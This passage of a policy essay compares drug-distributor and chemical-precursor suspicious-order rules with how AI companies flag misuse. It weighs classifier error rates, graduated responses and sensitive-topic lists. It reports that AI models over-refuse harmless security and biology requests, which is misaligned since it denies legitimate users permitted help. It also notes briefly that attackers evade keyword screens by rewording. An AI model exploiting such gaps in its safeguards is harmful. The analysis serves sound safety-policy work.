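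A second check helps more when it uses evidence that the first one lacked. On paper, the Masters protocol required this by having staff independently verify a pharmacy's explanation. An AI company could show reviewers the rest of the conversation or the account's history, since a reviewer who sees only the flagged message can add little.

### Pharmacies that hit a secret limit

In the drug supply, a flag can stop a sale automatically. The national *Final Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) requires McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen to set a threshold for each pharmacy's purchases of a controlled drug, block orders that exceed it, and report those orders to the states that want such reports. The distributors may not tell a pharmacy what its threshold is, how they calculated it, or that the pharmacy is close to reaching it. To get a higher threshold, the pharmacy has to give a reason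 and supply three months of data, and it may have to accept a site visit. These terms last ten years.

The settlement terms address abuses like those in the Huntington case, but they also made it harder for an honest pharmacy to clear itself of suspicion. Before the settlement, a pharmacist could explain a surge in demand and still receive the drugs, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Patients Find It Hard to Get Drugs Under Opioid Settlement*. Afterward, the caps seemed more rigid, and supplies stopped without notice.

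The limits took effect in July 2022. *Secret limits to stop 'suspicious' Xanax and Adderall orders* (Swetlitz, 2023) describes what happened to several independent pharmacists. Richard Glotzer, in New York State, received 100 pills for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from Cardinal in February 2023, down from about 3,700 the month before. Benjamin Jolley's pharmacy in Salt Lake City hit its limit for fentanyl lozenges, and Cardinal stopped shipping him any controlled substances while it reviewed his account. He turned away hundreds of patients, including people with cancer pain, chronic pain and ADHD.

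Other pharmacists found ways around the limits. Matt Weisser, near Seattle, sometimes bought a smaller number of double-strength pain pills for patients to cut in half. He also arranged with one patient's doctor to time a prescription to come due after the monthly limit reset. Both methods helped real patients, but a dishonest pharmacy could use them too.

Hospice patients were also affected, because many hospices rely on local pharmacies for controlled drugs. According to the Partnership to End Addiction's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, distributors canceled tens of thousands of orders, and those affected included hospice providers and rural patients who already drove long distances for care.

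The distributors had reasons for this. Krista Tongring, a compliance consultant and former DEA attorney, told Swetlitz that secrecy keeps pharmacies from arranging their orders to stay just under a limit. AmerisourceBergen said regulators had asked distributors to walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying medicine and preventing diversion. Cardinal acknowledged "some supply challenges" and said it worked with each customer to resolve them.

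Jolley, less charitably, thought Cardinal was sending his patients to pharmacies with other suppliers so that those suppliers would face any trouble with the authorities. The incentives make this plausible. A distributor loses a sale if it wrongly blocks an order, but it may face the states again if it wrongly ships one. The agreement weakens the incentive to block a little, because a distributor that documents a good-faith decision to keep a doubtful customer can't be penalized for that decision alone.

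These accounts show that the caps hurt some legitimate patients, but not how many. The number of canceled orders can't settle this, because it includes any that were headed for the black market. Nobody appears to have published the share of blocked orders that turned out to involve diversion, so the system's precision is unknown.

Patients who lose a legal supply may look for an illegal one. Anson's *Are Rx Drug Databases 'Trojan Horses' for Law Enforcement?* reports that about 9% of the more than 3,600 pain patients in a Pain News Network survey said they had turned to illegal drugs. The survey concerned patients whose doctors had cut their doses or stopped their opioids, so it does not measure the effect of distributors' caps. Readers of a patient-advocacy site are also likely to have had worse experiences than most patients. Still, the survey suggests that a false alarm can cause the kind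 of drug use that monitoring is supposed to prevent.

Caps based on past sales can also hide the demand they block. Wosińska and Graham describe this problem in DEA's national quotas in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*. When a quota holds sales below what patients need, those low sales become the basis for the next quota. The same could happen to a pharmacy's threshold if its distributor counts only the orders it shipped. The reverse happened at Masters, where limits crept upward.

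### Buprenorphine

The caps are hardest to defend for buprenorphine, which reduces craving and withdrawal in people addicted to opioids. It is also an opioid, so distributors monitor it like other controlled substances, but it carries little risk of overdose. *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* (Varisco, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found it in only about 2% of opioid overdose deaths, and nearly all of those deaths also involved another substance. Treatment with drugs of this kind cuts the risk of death by more than half, yet only about one in four people with opioid addiction receives any medication for it.

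The settlement partly addresses the problem by leaving buprenorphine off its list of ten highly diverted drugs and requiring the distributors to consider access to addiction treatment before adding to that list. But it still requires thresholds for all controlled substances. It also treats unusually fast growth in a pharmacy's orders for controlled substances as a warning sign, and names buprenorphine without naloxone, an ingredient that discourages injection, as a high-risk product.

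A pharmacy that starts serving a new addiction clinic will therefore look suspicious. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), the distributors' trade body, acknowledges in *Expanding Access to Medications for Opioid Use Disorder (MOUD)* that as more doctors prescribe these drugs, pharmacies will order more and distributors may flag more of their orders as suspicious. At the end of 2022, Congress abolished the special waiver that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine. That change was meant to increase orders, but a threshold based on past orders would treat the increase as a deviation.

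Varisco and colleagues interviewed 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia, mostly in focus groups. The pharmacists described hitting ordering caps without warning and then waiting four weeks or more before they could buy controlled drugs again. One pharmacy shared a corner with an addiction treatment center and ran out with two weeks left in its ordering period. Some pharmacists lost access to every opioid after exceeding the limit for one. Others rationed their stock. One Texas pharmacist described limiting prescriptions from out of town to keep enough for regular customers with cancer.

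The same study cites evidence that interrupting treatment for two weeks or less increases a patient's risk of death. The *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025), from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), names distributors' thresholds as a key barrier to access and warns that lapses in treatment can be fatal.

Surveys of patients suggest a smaller role for the caps. *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment* (Hendy, Hill and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 601 patients in five states in August and September 2024. In the past year, 192 of them (32%) had gone without buprenorphine because they couldn't fill a prescription, 47 of them for at least a week. Of the 165 patients who explained what had gone wrong at the pharmacy, 90 said it had to order the drug, and only 15 said it could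 not order any because of an order limit or a shortage.

The count of 15 may be too low. A patient doesn't know why the pharmacy is out of buprenorphine, and a pharmacist who stocks little of it for fear of a cap will just say that he has to order it. The survey also reached only people still in treatment with one telemedicine company, so it missed anyone who had given up. Most of the fill problems were eventually resolved, though, and about 90% of the patients were satisfied with how they filled their prescriptions.

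A letter released by Senator Capito's office (2023) cites a survey in which 31% of pharmacy respondents did not stock buprenorphine because of ordering limits they believed DEA had imposed. DEA has never set such limits. A vague rule with severe penalties had made people much more cautious than it required.

*Barriers to Buprenorphine Dispensing by Medicaid-Participating Community Retail Pharmacies* (Freeman, Hammerslag and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% of the pharmacies that dispensed opioids to Medicaid patients in 2019 also dispensed buprenorphine. Pharmacies dispensed varenicline, an uncontrolled drug for quitting smoking, at similar rates. If a drug with no suspicious order rules is about as hard to find as buprenorphine, some of the difficulty must have causes other than the caps, such as low demand or poor payment. These data predate the settlement, so they can't rule out later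 harm from the caps.

The national trends are no clearer. *Buprenorphine Available at 39.4 Percent of U.S. Pharmacies in 2023* (Jenny Guadamuz and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of pharmacies dispensing buprenorphine every month rose from 33.1% in 2017 to 39.4% in 2023. *Buprenorphine Dispensed by Pharmacies and Administered in Emergency Departments* (Guy, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that availability increased between 2019 and 2025, but the amount pharmacies dispensed fell after 2021. The fall began before the caps did, so the caps can't have started it, though they may have made it worse. The caps probably do serious harm in particular places, such as the pharmacy beside the treatment center, without changing the national figures much.

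#### What regulators did about it

DEA responded mainly with letters. Its 2023 letter urged distributors to review their buprenorphine thresholds. In December 2025, it wrote that it "does not have a role" in setting or revising them, and pointed to the settlement. This is legally accurate, but a LexBlog commentary argued that DEA's enforcement and public statements still influence what distributors decide to flag. A distributor deciding whether to relax a threshold will probably give more weight to DEA's past penalties than to its encouragement.

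Varisco and colleagues also asked 22 experts what to do. The panel recommended that distributors monitor buprenorphine separately from other drugs and approve increases urgently, and that DEA give them clearer guidance. It had also agreed that distributors should warn a pharmacy in writing before restricting its supply, but reviewers dropped that recommendation because the settlement seemed to forbid it.

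In September 2024, Senator Martin Heinrich introduced the *BUPE for Recovery Act* (2024), which would have exempted buprenorphine from suspicious order reports until the opioid emergency ended. His office cited a survey of treatment providers in which 84% of their patients were said to face delays, far more than patients themselves reported to Hendy and colleagues. The bill did not get past the Judiciary Committee in that Congress. In July 2026, Wosińska and Graham were still urging DEA to finish its suspicious orders rule.

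Exempting buprenorphine from suspicious order reporting would be a sensible response to a low base rate of serious harm. If diverted buprenorphine rarely kills anyone and missed doses often endanger patients, even a fairly precise flag may do more harm than good. But the settlement's thresholds would still apply, so the states and distributors would also have to change their agreement.

### Defensive reporting

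False alarms are more likely when the people who raise them don't bear the consequences. Suppose a compliance officer can file a report for $100 of staff time, and the company would owe $1 million for failing to report a real case. Filing costs less than the expected penalty whenever the chance that a case is real is above $100 divided by $1 million, or one in 10,000. The officer would then report customers who are almost certainly innocent. This defensive reporting doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest.

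False alarms also make it harder for the agency that receives the reports to find serious cases. If the agency can read 500 reports a month and companies send 500, of which 50 are serious, it finds all 50. If the companies then become frightened and send 50,000 a month, of which 60 are serious, an agency that still reads only 500, chosen at random, will find fewer than one serious case a month on average.

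The economist Előd Takáts formalized this argument in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and its reports are useful because they identify the suspicious ones. If the fine for failing to report is too high, the bank reports everyone, and the government can no longer use the reports to decide whom to investigate. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would pay something for each false alarm.

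Banks provide the best-measured example. In the United States, a bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it suspects money laundering or certain other crimes. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over its reports and forbids it from telling the customer about them. A bank that fails to report can face very large penalties, but there is no comparable penalty for reporting too much. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included thousands of missing reports.

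Banks filed about 163,000 of these reports in 2000 and more than 520,000 in 2005, after several large penalties. That year the head of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that receives the reports, warned that "defensive filings" of little value were cluttering its database. By the 2023 fiscal year, financial businesses of all kinds were filing about 4.6 million a year. Fraud had also grown, and more businesses had to file, so fear of penalties can't explain the whole increase.

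*Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions. In 2017, they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4% of the reports. If that share held for all 640,000, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

The institute wants lighter duties for its members. Whether investigators call a bank back is also a poor measure of a report's usefulness, because they can search the reports without contacting anyone, and an old report may help them years later. GAO surveyed personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report, and more than 72% said they had used reports from banks, including routine reports of large cash transactions, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A searchable database gives even weak reports some value, which DEA's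 paper folders did not.

Regulators have begun to reduce the pressure on banks to file suspicious activity reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking agencies told banks that they do not have to document every decision not to file. They also said that cash transactions near the $10,000 reporting limit do not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the limit. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change, under which a bank with a properly designed program would generally face enforcement only for significant or systemic failures in running it.

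Pharmacists protect themselves in similar ways. Anson reports that the sociologist Elizabeth Chiarello interviewed 118 pharmacists in six states about prescription databases and found that they question patients and "document interactions defensively". These records help the pharmacist if an inspector comes, whether or not they help anyone find diversion.

The FinCEN proposal suggests that an AI reporting law would do better to penalize companies for running a poor system for months than for each missed report. A company would not be liable for a reasonable, recorded judgment about a single user. The agency could also publish the share of each company's reports that it found useful, which would at least embarrass companies that sent thousands of empty reports.

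### Error rates of AI classifiers

AI companies publish few error rates, and the best figures cover a narrow subject. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers meant to stop people from tricking a model into helping with weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

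A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. A detector that needs little compute checks the main model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The two use partly different evidence, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of two programs that examine the same text.

This is a large improvement, and lower than the invented classifier's 0.1%. At 100 million requests a day, it would still mean refusing about 50,000, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The figure also can't be applied to every kind of misuse, because questions about nerve agents are rare and distinctive, while a request to find a software flaw may come from the software's owner or from a thief.

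An average rate also doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are distributed. Suppose 1% of the 100 million requests concern biology, and all 50,000 refusals fall on those. Then 5% of biology questions are refused, and a biologist who asks 20 questions a day is refused about once a day, while someone who asks only for recipes is never refused. The pharmacy next to the treatment center is in the biologist's position, because the system treats its ordinary work as abnormal.

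Biologists and security researchers complain that models refuse harmless requests, and tests support them. *FORTRESS* (Knight and colleagues, 2025) gave models 500 dangerous prompts on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and fraud, each paired with a harmless version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risky answers and 22 for refusing harmless prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and about 1. Both models are old now, but the test illustrates why a company should publish the two figures together, since either is easy to improve by making the other worse.

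*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real requests from a student competition in which teams defend computer networks. Models refused requests that contained alarming security terms 2.7 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused about 44% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and about 34% of requests for help analyzing malware. Telling the model that the user had permission made refusals more common. Attackers would soon learn to avoid the alarming words that honest defenders have no reason to avoid.

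#### Milder responses

A false alarm does less harm if the response to a flag is mild. When Anthropic's weapons classifiers stopped a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, users could continue with an older, less capable model. Anthropic said the classifiers might flag normal content, but that it had cut such mistakes to a tenth of their original level. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. It could send requests that looked like risky security work to the older GPT-5.2.

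The model can also answer in less detail. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had trained the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. The virology student could learn why some flu viruses spread more easily than others without receiving a laboratory procedure. This works best when the dangerous part of an answer can be separated from the useful part. A security engineer who needs to test an exploit may find a general explanation useless.

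The company could also delay its response. That would annoy someone in a live conversation, but a program working on a long task overnight could wait an hour for a slower check. The company could use the time to look for evidence that the first classifier didn't have, as a distributor does when it calls a pharmacy.

Mild responses also have problems. An attacker may learn from a guarded answer which words triggered it and try others, although he could learn much the same from an outright refusal. Secretly switching to an older model is worse for honest users, because a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may trust a mistake or spend hours trying to fix it. The company should usually tell the user about the switch, even though this also gives attackers a little information.

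### A separate threshold for each response

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm that a response would prevent if the user is dangerous, and *C* the harm it would do if the user is innocent. The response does more good than harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Here are some invented values, in arbitrary units of harm:

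| Response | Harm to an innocent user (*C*) | Harm prevented (*H*) | Minimum *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed answer | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Account ban | 200 | 2,000 | 9% |
| Police referral | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

The first classifier's precision of 0.09% is high enough to justify a less detailed answer but far too low for a ban. Two independent checks would have a precision of 45%, enough for a ban but just short of what a referral to the police requires. If the second check wrongly confirmed a tenth of the false alarms, precision would be 0.8%, too low even for a ban. A single threshold for all three responses would either send the police to thousands of innocent people or give dangerous users full answers until the company was nearly sure they were dangerous.

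*H* should include only the harm that a milder response would fail to prevent. If a guarded answer already withholds the recipe for a poison, a ban adds less protection than it seems to. This restriction matters for catastrophic risks, because a huge *H* could otherwise justify almost any response to almost any suspicion.

Urgency can lower the threshold for a referral. If a user may be about to attack a school and a call to the police could prevent 100,000 units of harm, the minimum *p* falls from 50% to about 5%. The company should call even if the user is probably joking or fantasizing. When a user asks about pathogens but shows no sign of a plan, the police can prevent much less harm, so a referral needs stronger evidence.

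Wrongly refusing a request usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time, or an hour if they have to find the information elsewhere. It can do far more harm if the person is treating a poisoned patient or responding to a cyberattack, so the company should not assume that refusal is always safe.

A wrongful ban can do more harm than it seems to. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and a human reviewer who didn't know about the request agreed. Google closed the father's account, and he lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

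In that case the ban did more lasting damage than the police inquiry, because a detective gathered new evidence and Google apparently gave it too little weight on appeal. A company can lower *C* for a ban by letting users download their data and having a new reviewer consider the appeal. It could then act on weaker evidence while doing less harm to innocent people.

Police encounters are harder to make safe because the company doesn't control what the officers do. In October 2025, software at a high school in Baltimore County mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Security staff reviewed the alert and canceled it, but the principal, who had not seen the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old. A company that refers a user to the police should therefore tell them how sure it is and name a person who can withdraw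 the warning at any hour.

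## How precursor chemicals are screened

The drug rules cover finished medicines, while precursor rules apply earlier, to chemicals that have lawful uses but that criminals can turn into illegal drugs or explosives. Governments list these chemicals and require sellers to watch who buys them, hoping to discover plans for a drug laboratory or a bomb before anyone builds it. The lists also include solvents, which, unlike precursors in the strict sense, do not become part of the finished drug.

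A seller of chemicals usually has less evidence for judging an order than a drug distributor does. Only registered businesses can order oxycodone, and its lawful purpose is obvious. Acetone is in nail polish remover and paint thinner, and anyone can buy it. A law that treated every acetone buyer as a suspect would be useless, so listing a chemical only tells sellers which sales to watch. They must report a sale only if something about it or the buyer looks suspicious.

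### The UN tables and the US lists

The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking lists chemicals in two tables, Table I and Table II. Governments have to monitor international trade in the chemicals in both tables, and companies that trade in them have to report suspicious orders to the authorities.

If an importing country asks, the exporting country must notify it before each shipment of a Table I chemical, such as ephedrine or potassium permanganate. The notice lists the exporter, importer, chemical, quantity and expected date. Officials in the importing country can then check that the buyer exists and plausibly needs that much, while there is still time to stop the shipment. The convention does not require these notices for Table II chemicals, such as acetone and sulfuric acid.

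The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that oversees the UN drug treaties, runs the online system through which governments exchange the notices. More than 190 countries and territories took part in 2025, and the system covered over 34,000 planned shipments, according to UN News (2026). That is about 93 a day, compared with nearly 200,000 transactions a day in ARCOS, so officials can examine shipments one at a time. The number of notices doesn't measure how many shipments still reached criminals, and smugglers who mislabel their cargo never send a notice.

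The United States has its own two lists, which date from a 1988 law. List II contains chemicals that illegal manufacturers use, and List I contains those that are also important to making the drug. DEA's *List I and II Regulated Chemicals* (2025) puts pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, on List I. It puts potassium permanganate on List II, the looser list, although the chemical is in the stricter UN table. Companies that handle List I chemicals generally have to register with DEA, while those that handle only List II chemicals do not.

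Under *21 U.S.C. § 830*, a seller must identify the buyer, who must show proof of identity. The seller must also report any regulated sale that involves an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or anything else the seller believes may point to illegal use. According to DEA's *Reporting Regulated Transactions Involving Listed Chemicals*, an August 2023 letter to sellers, the seller tells the local DEA office at the earliest practicable opportunity and follows up in writing within 15 days.

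The chemical rule is better designed than the opioid rule in at least one respect. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each report to describe the circumstances behind it, such as why the method of payment was uncommon. DEA's field offices wanted this kind of explanation from opioid distributors and often didn't get it.

DEA can also tell sellers whom to watch for. *Section 1310.05 Reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a seller to report any proposed deal with a person whom DEA has described to it in advance. This helps with the weakest part of any suspicion rule, that a shopkeeper sees one sale and knows nothing else about the customer. DEA does not appear to publish how many reports chemical sellers file or what it does with them.

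### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, also has two lists. One covers nine restricted chemicals, including nitric acid, hydrogen peroxide and ammonium nitrate, which private individuals may not buy, possess or use above a set concentration. A member state may license individuals to buy four of the nine in somewhat stronger form, but not the other five.

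Another nine chemicals, including acetone and aluminum powder, are only reportable. Anyone may buy them, but sellers must report suspicious transactions, as they do for restricted chemicals. The EU bans strong forms of the restricted chemicals because households can do without them, but too many people need these nine.

Countries have used the licensing option differently. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists prohibitions in France, Italy and Poland, among others, while Sweden licenses four substances and Portugal one.

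A transaction is suspicious if the seller has reasonable grounds to suspect that the customer wants the chemical for a homemade explosive. The regulation lists warning signs that a shop assistant could notice. The customer may be unable to explain what the chemical is for, ask for an unusual quantity or combination, refuse to show identification, or insist on paying a large sum in cash. DEA's opioid regulation, by comparison, gives only the size, pattern and frequency of orders as examples.

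The seller has 24 hours to report a suspicious purchase or attempted purchase to a national contact point, which must be available day and night. The 24 hours begin when the seller considers the transaction suspicious, so a seller who first has doubts a week after the sale can still report on time. The seller may refuse a suspicious sale but, unlike a drug distributor, doesn't have to. Completing the sale might help the police if they can follow the buyer, but it also gives the buyer the chemical.

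Online marketplaces, where other companies sell their goods, have the same duty to detect and report suspicious transactions. They don't have to check each buyer's identity themselves, but they must inform their sellers of the rules and help them comply. The regulation says this is not a general duty to monitor users. A marketplace isn't liable for a suspicious sale it missed, provided its procedures were reasonable.

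It is hard to tell whether this screening works. Attackers used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, while an earlier EU regulation on the same chemicals was in force. When the EU replaced that regulation, it acknowledged that the controls had not adequately kept the chemicals from criminals.

Since 2022, member states have had to send the European Commission yearly counts of suspicious transaction reports. The Commission also had to complete an evaluation by February 2, 2026. In November 2025 it said the evaluation was still under way, after a public consultation from March to June. It does not appear to have published the counts or a finished evaluation. Even good counts would only measure how often sellers were worried. To learn whether the reports prevent attacks, the Commission would also need to know what the police found when they followed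 them up.

### What the controls did to drug markets

Researchers know far more about drug precursors, because they can track drug prices and purity month by month. In the most famous case, the US government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors in mid-1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

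The higher price lasted only about four months, and within 18 months purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests had returned almost to their old levels. A year or so with far fewer people in hospital is still a benefit, and few drug policies have been shown to produce one that large.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of such measures, most of them American and most about methamphetamine. The studies covered 37 measures, of which the reviewers judged 14 effective:

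| Target of the measure | Measures studied | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a supplier | 2 | 2 |

The count of 14 is probably too high, because it counts the 1995 closure and a federal chemicals law of the same year separately. Studies of the law found that purity fell by 68 percentage points and hospital admissions in California fell by 48%. These figures are so close to Dobkin and Nicosia's that both groups of researchers were probably measuring the same declines. It is hard to say how much of those declines the law caused.

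The other closure, of a Mexican pharmaceutical company in 2007, also had a large effect. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico, and voluntary admissions fell by 48% in Texas. In both cases the authorities removed a source that many illegal manufacturers depended on.

Controls on the ingredients of heroin and cocaine seem to have had longer-lasting effects than controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine. After the 1988 law took effect in the United States, the price of heroin rose by 93%, and the disruption lasted two to five years. After a 2006 rule on sodium permanganate, the price of cocaine doubled and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by about a third. Researchers saw little or no recovery over the next five to eight years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that heroin and cocaine producers can't move their operations or change ingredients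 as easily as methamphetamine producers can.

The cocaine result needs more support. If the rule cut production in South America, every country that imports South American cocaine should have had a similar shortage, and the reviewers call for studies to check this. They also judged seven of the 26 studies to be at high risk of having results influenced by an unrelated event.

#### Limits on cold medicine

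Many American states restricted retail sales of pseudoephedrine between 2004 and 2006, because small producers were making methamphetamine from cold medicine. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared states that adopted these laws at different times. They estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found no change in the drug's price or in how many people used it.

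Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that the number of small laboratories fell, but they again saw no sign of an effect on price. The largest producers had never depended on pharmacies, and some of the smaller ones got around the limits in other states by making many small purchases.

Imports from Mexico explain much of this. Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose results Giommoni and colleagues summarize, estimated that the state laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Mexican producers then took a larger share of the market, which offset 62% to 83% of the price rise that would otherwise have followed. They estimated that prices still rose by 30% to 55%, depending on the distance from the border. This estimate conflicts with the studies that found no effect on price, and Giommoni and colleagues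 don't fully resolve the disagreement.

Reducing the number of home laboratories is worthwhile in itself, since they can explode and poison the children who live with them. But the laws did not reduce addiction. The Czech Republic had a similar result after it restricted sales in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, and found that organized crime became more involved in the trade. Traffickers bought the ingredients in neighboring countries with looser rules.

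None of these studies isolates the effect of suspicious transaction reports. The laws combined reports with registration, record-keeping, identity checks and limits on quantity, and Giommoni and colleagues could not tell which of these reduced the supply. The studies also did not measure how strictly the authorities enforced the rules. The evidence supports controlling ingredients, but offers little support for the claim that the controls work because of sellers' suspicions.

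### Makers switch and the lists follow

In a March 2026 rule, DEA described illegal manufacturers as turning to unregulated chemicals to avoid detection. Some of these are designer precursors, which chemists develop to avoid the lists of regulated chemicals and which usually have no lawful use. Banning one has almost no effect on legitimate companies, so governments don't face the trade-off they face with acetone. Governments have more trouble identifying the chemical before manufacturers switch to another.

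The American procedure is slow. In October 2024, DEA announced in *Possible Control of Phenethyl Bromide as a List I Chemical* that it was considering control of phenethyl bromide, which illegal fentanyl makers were using. On July 9, 2026, it proposed to list the phenethyl halides, the family that includes phenethyl bromide. On August 3, it proposed to amend the entry for another chemical, which it had listed in 2021. By December 4, more than two years after the first notice, DEA had published no final rule on either proposal.

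Such a delay gives honest businesses time to object, but it also lets illegal manufacturers learn which chemicals to stockpile. Regulators can respond by listing a whole family of related chemicals at once. In April 2026, the DEA added a methamphetamine precursor to List I together with a range of close variants (DEA, 2026). The UN did the same in 2024, when it added 16 closely related designer precursors to its tables. A family listing can block a substitute before anyone sells it, though a broadly defined family may include chemicals that honest companies need.

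A list can also include chemicals that nobody is misusing. In 2005 the United States began to regulate mixtures containing acetic anhydride, which is used to make heroin, and the heroin market did not react. Giommoni and colleagues think producers were not using the mixtures. The rule may still have kept producers from turning to them later, but this is hard to prove.

For chemicals outside the tables, the UN relies on voluntary cooperation. INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* describes a surveillance list of unlisted chemicals found in illegal drug production. Only governments can see the list, presumably because a public version would show traffickers which chemicals to buy. Governments can also send each other voluntary notices about shipments of these chemicals and exchange information about seizures. The process for changing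 the tables is more formal. According to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), the convention requires the UN's drug commission to review periodically whether the tables are still adequate.

The European Union has recently sped up its own listing of precursors. Its drugs agency assessed precursors for the first time in 2025, and EU controls on nine of them took effect on September 18, 2026 (EUDA, 2026). The European Commission also proposed a broader reform in December 2025, alongside its *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). A single regulation would replace the two that now cover trade within the EU and trade with other countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026). The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in June 2026.

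Under EU law, the European Commission can add a chemical to the list of reportable explosives precursors without a new law, and in an emergency the addition takes effect at once. A single country can also restrict an unlisted chemical on its own while the Commission considers whether the rest of the EU should follow. This division is sensible because a duty to report does less harm than a ban if the authorities are wrong about a chemical.

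### A list of sensitive topics for AI

The AI counterpart would be a list of subjects that trigger a closer check of any request that mentions them. Much of this list already exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention has public schedules of toxic chemicals and their precursors, and the US government publishes a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to handle. An AI company could take its subjects from these, and a simple program could search requests for them, using very little compute, before a slower misuse classifier ran. The company, its users and a regulator could all agree on whether a name was on the list, but they could not all agree on what counts as "suspicious".

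A broad list would flag too many innocent people. Suppose the invented AI service from earlier, which receives 100 dangerous requests among 100 million a day, uses a list of common words such as "poison", "virus" and "explosive". If 1 million requests contain one of these words and 80 of those are dangerous, one flagged request in 12,500 is dangerous, a precision of 0.008%. Under the invented figures used earlier to weigh responses to a flag, even giving a less detailed answer is justified only if the precision is at least 0.05%.

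Now suppose the list covers only a few specialized subjects. It flags 2,000 requests a day, 20 of them dangerous. That 1% precision is more than enough to justify a less detailed answer or a second check, but well short of the 9% needed for a ban. The narrow list misses 80 of the 100 dangerous requests, so the company would still need other ways to find them. But only 1,980 honest users face a closer check, instead of almost a million.

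Chemical law handles a similar imbalance by separating whether a chemical is listed from whether a sale is suspicious. Selling acetone to a stranger doesn't require a report, because its listing only means that the seller should pay attention. An AI company could treat topics the same way. It would send a question about a listed toxin to a better classifier, and consider a referral only if the user also showed some sign of bad intent.

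Some of the EU's warning signs might also apply to AI misuse. A customer who can't explain what a chemical is for resembles a user who claims to be a toxicologist but doesn't know the field's basic terms. An AI model could detect that mismatch more reliably than a shop assistant. It would be weak evidence, though, since beginners also ask confused questions, and a well-prepared attacker would learn the vocabulary first.

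Information also differs from chemicals in that it isn't used up. A methamphetamine producer needs more pseudoephedrine for every batch, so cutting off a supplier hurts even producers who have known the recipe for years. If an AI model answers a dangerous question, the user can keep the answer and copy it for other people, even if the company bans the user the next day. A report made within the EU's 24-hour limit would therefore come too late to keep the information from the user, though the police might still have time to prevent its use.

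This difference is smaller when an attacker needs continuing help. Someone who has instructions but keeps failing to make them work may return with new questions for weeks. Answering them is more like supplying chemicals, because the company can stop at any point and leave the attacker with an unfinished project.

Substitution is also much easier with words than with chemicals. A drug producer who wants to avoid a listed chemical needs a chemist, a supplier and probably months of work, while an AI user needs only seconds to replace a listed name with a nickname, a description or a word in another language. An AI developer who screened for listed words would face DEA's problem with unlisted chemicals many times a day, and any fixed list would soon be out of date.

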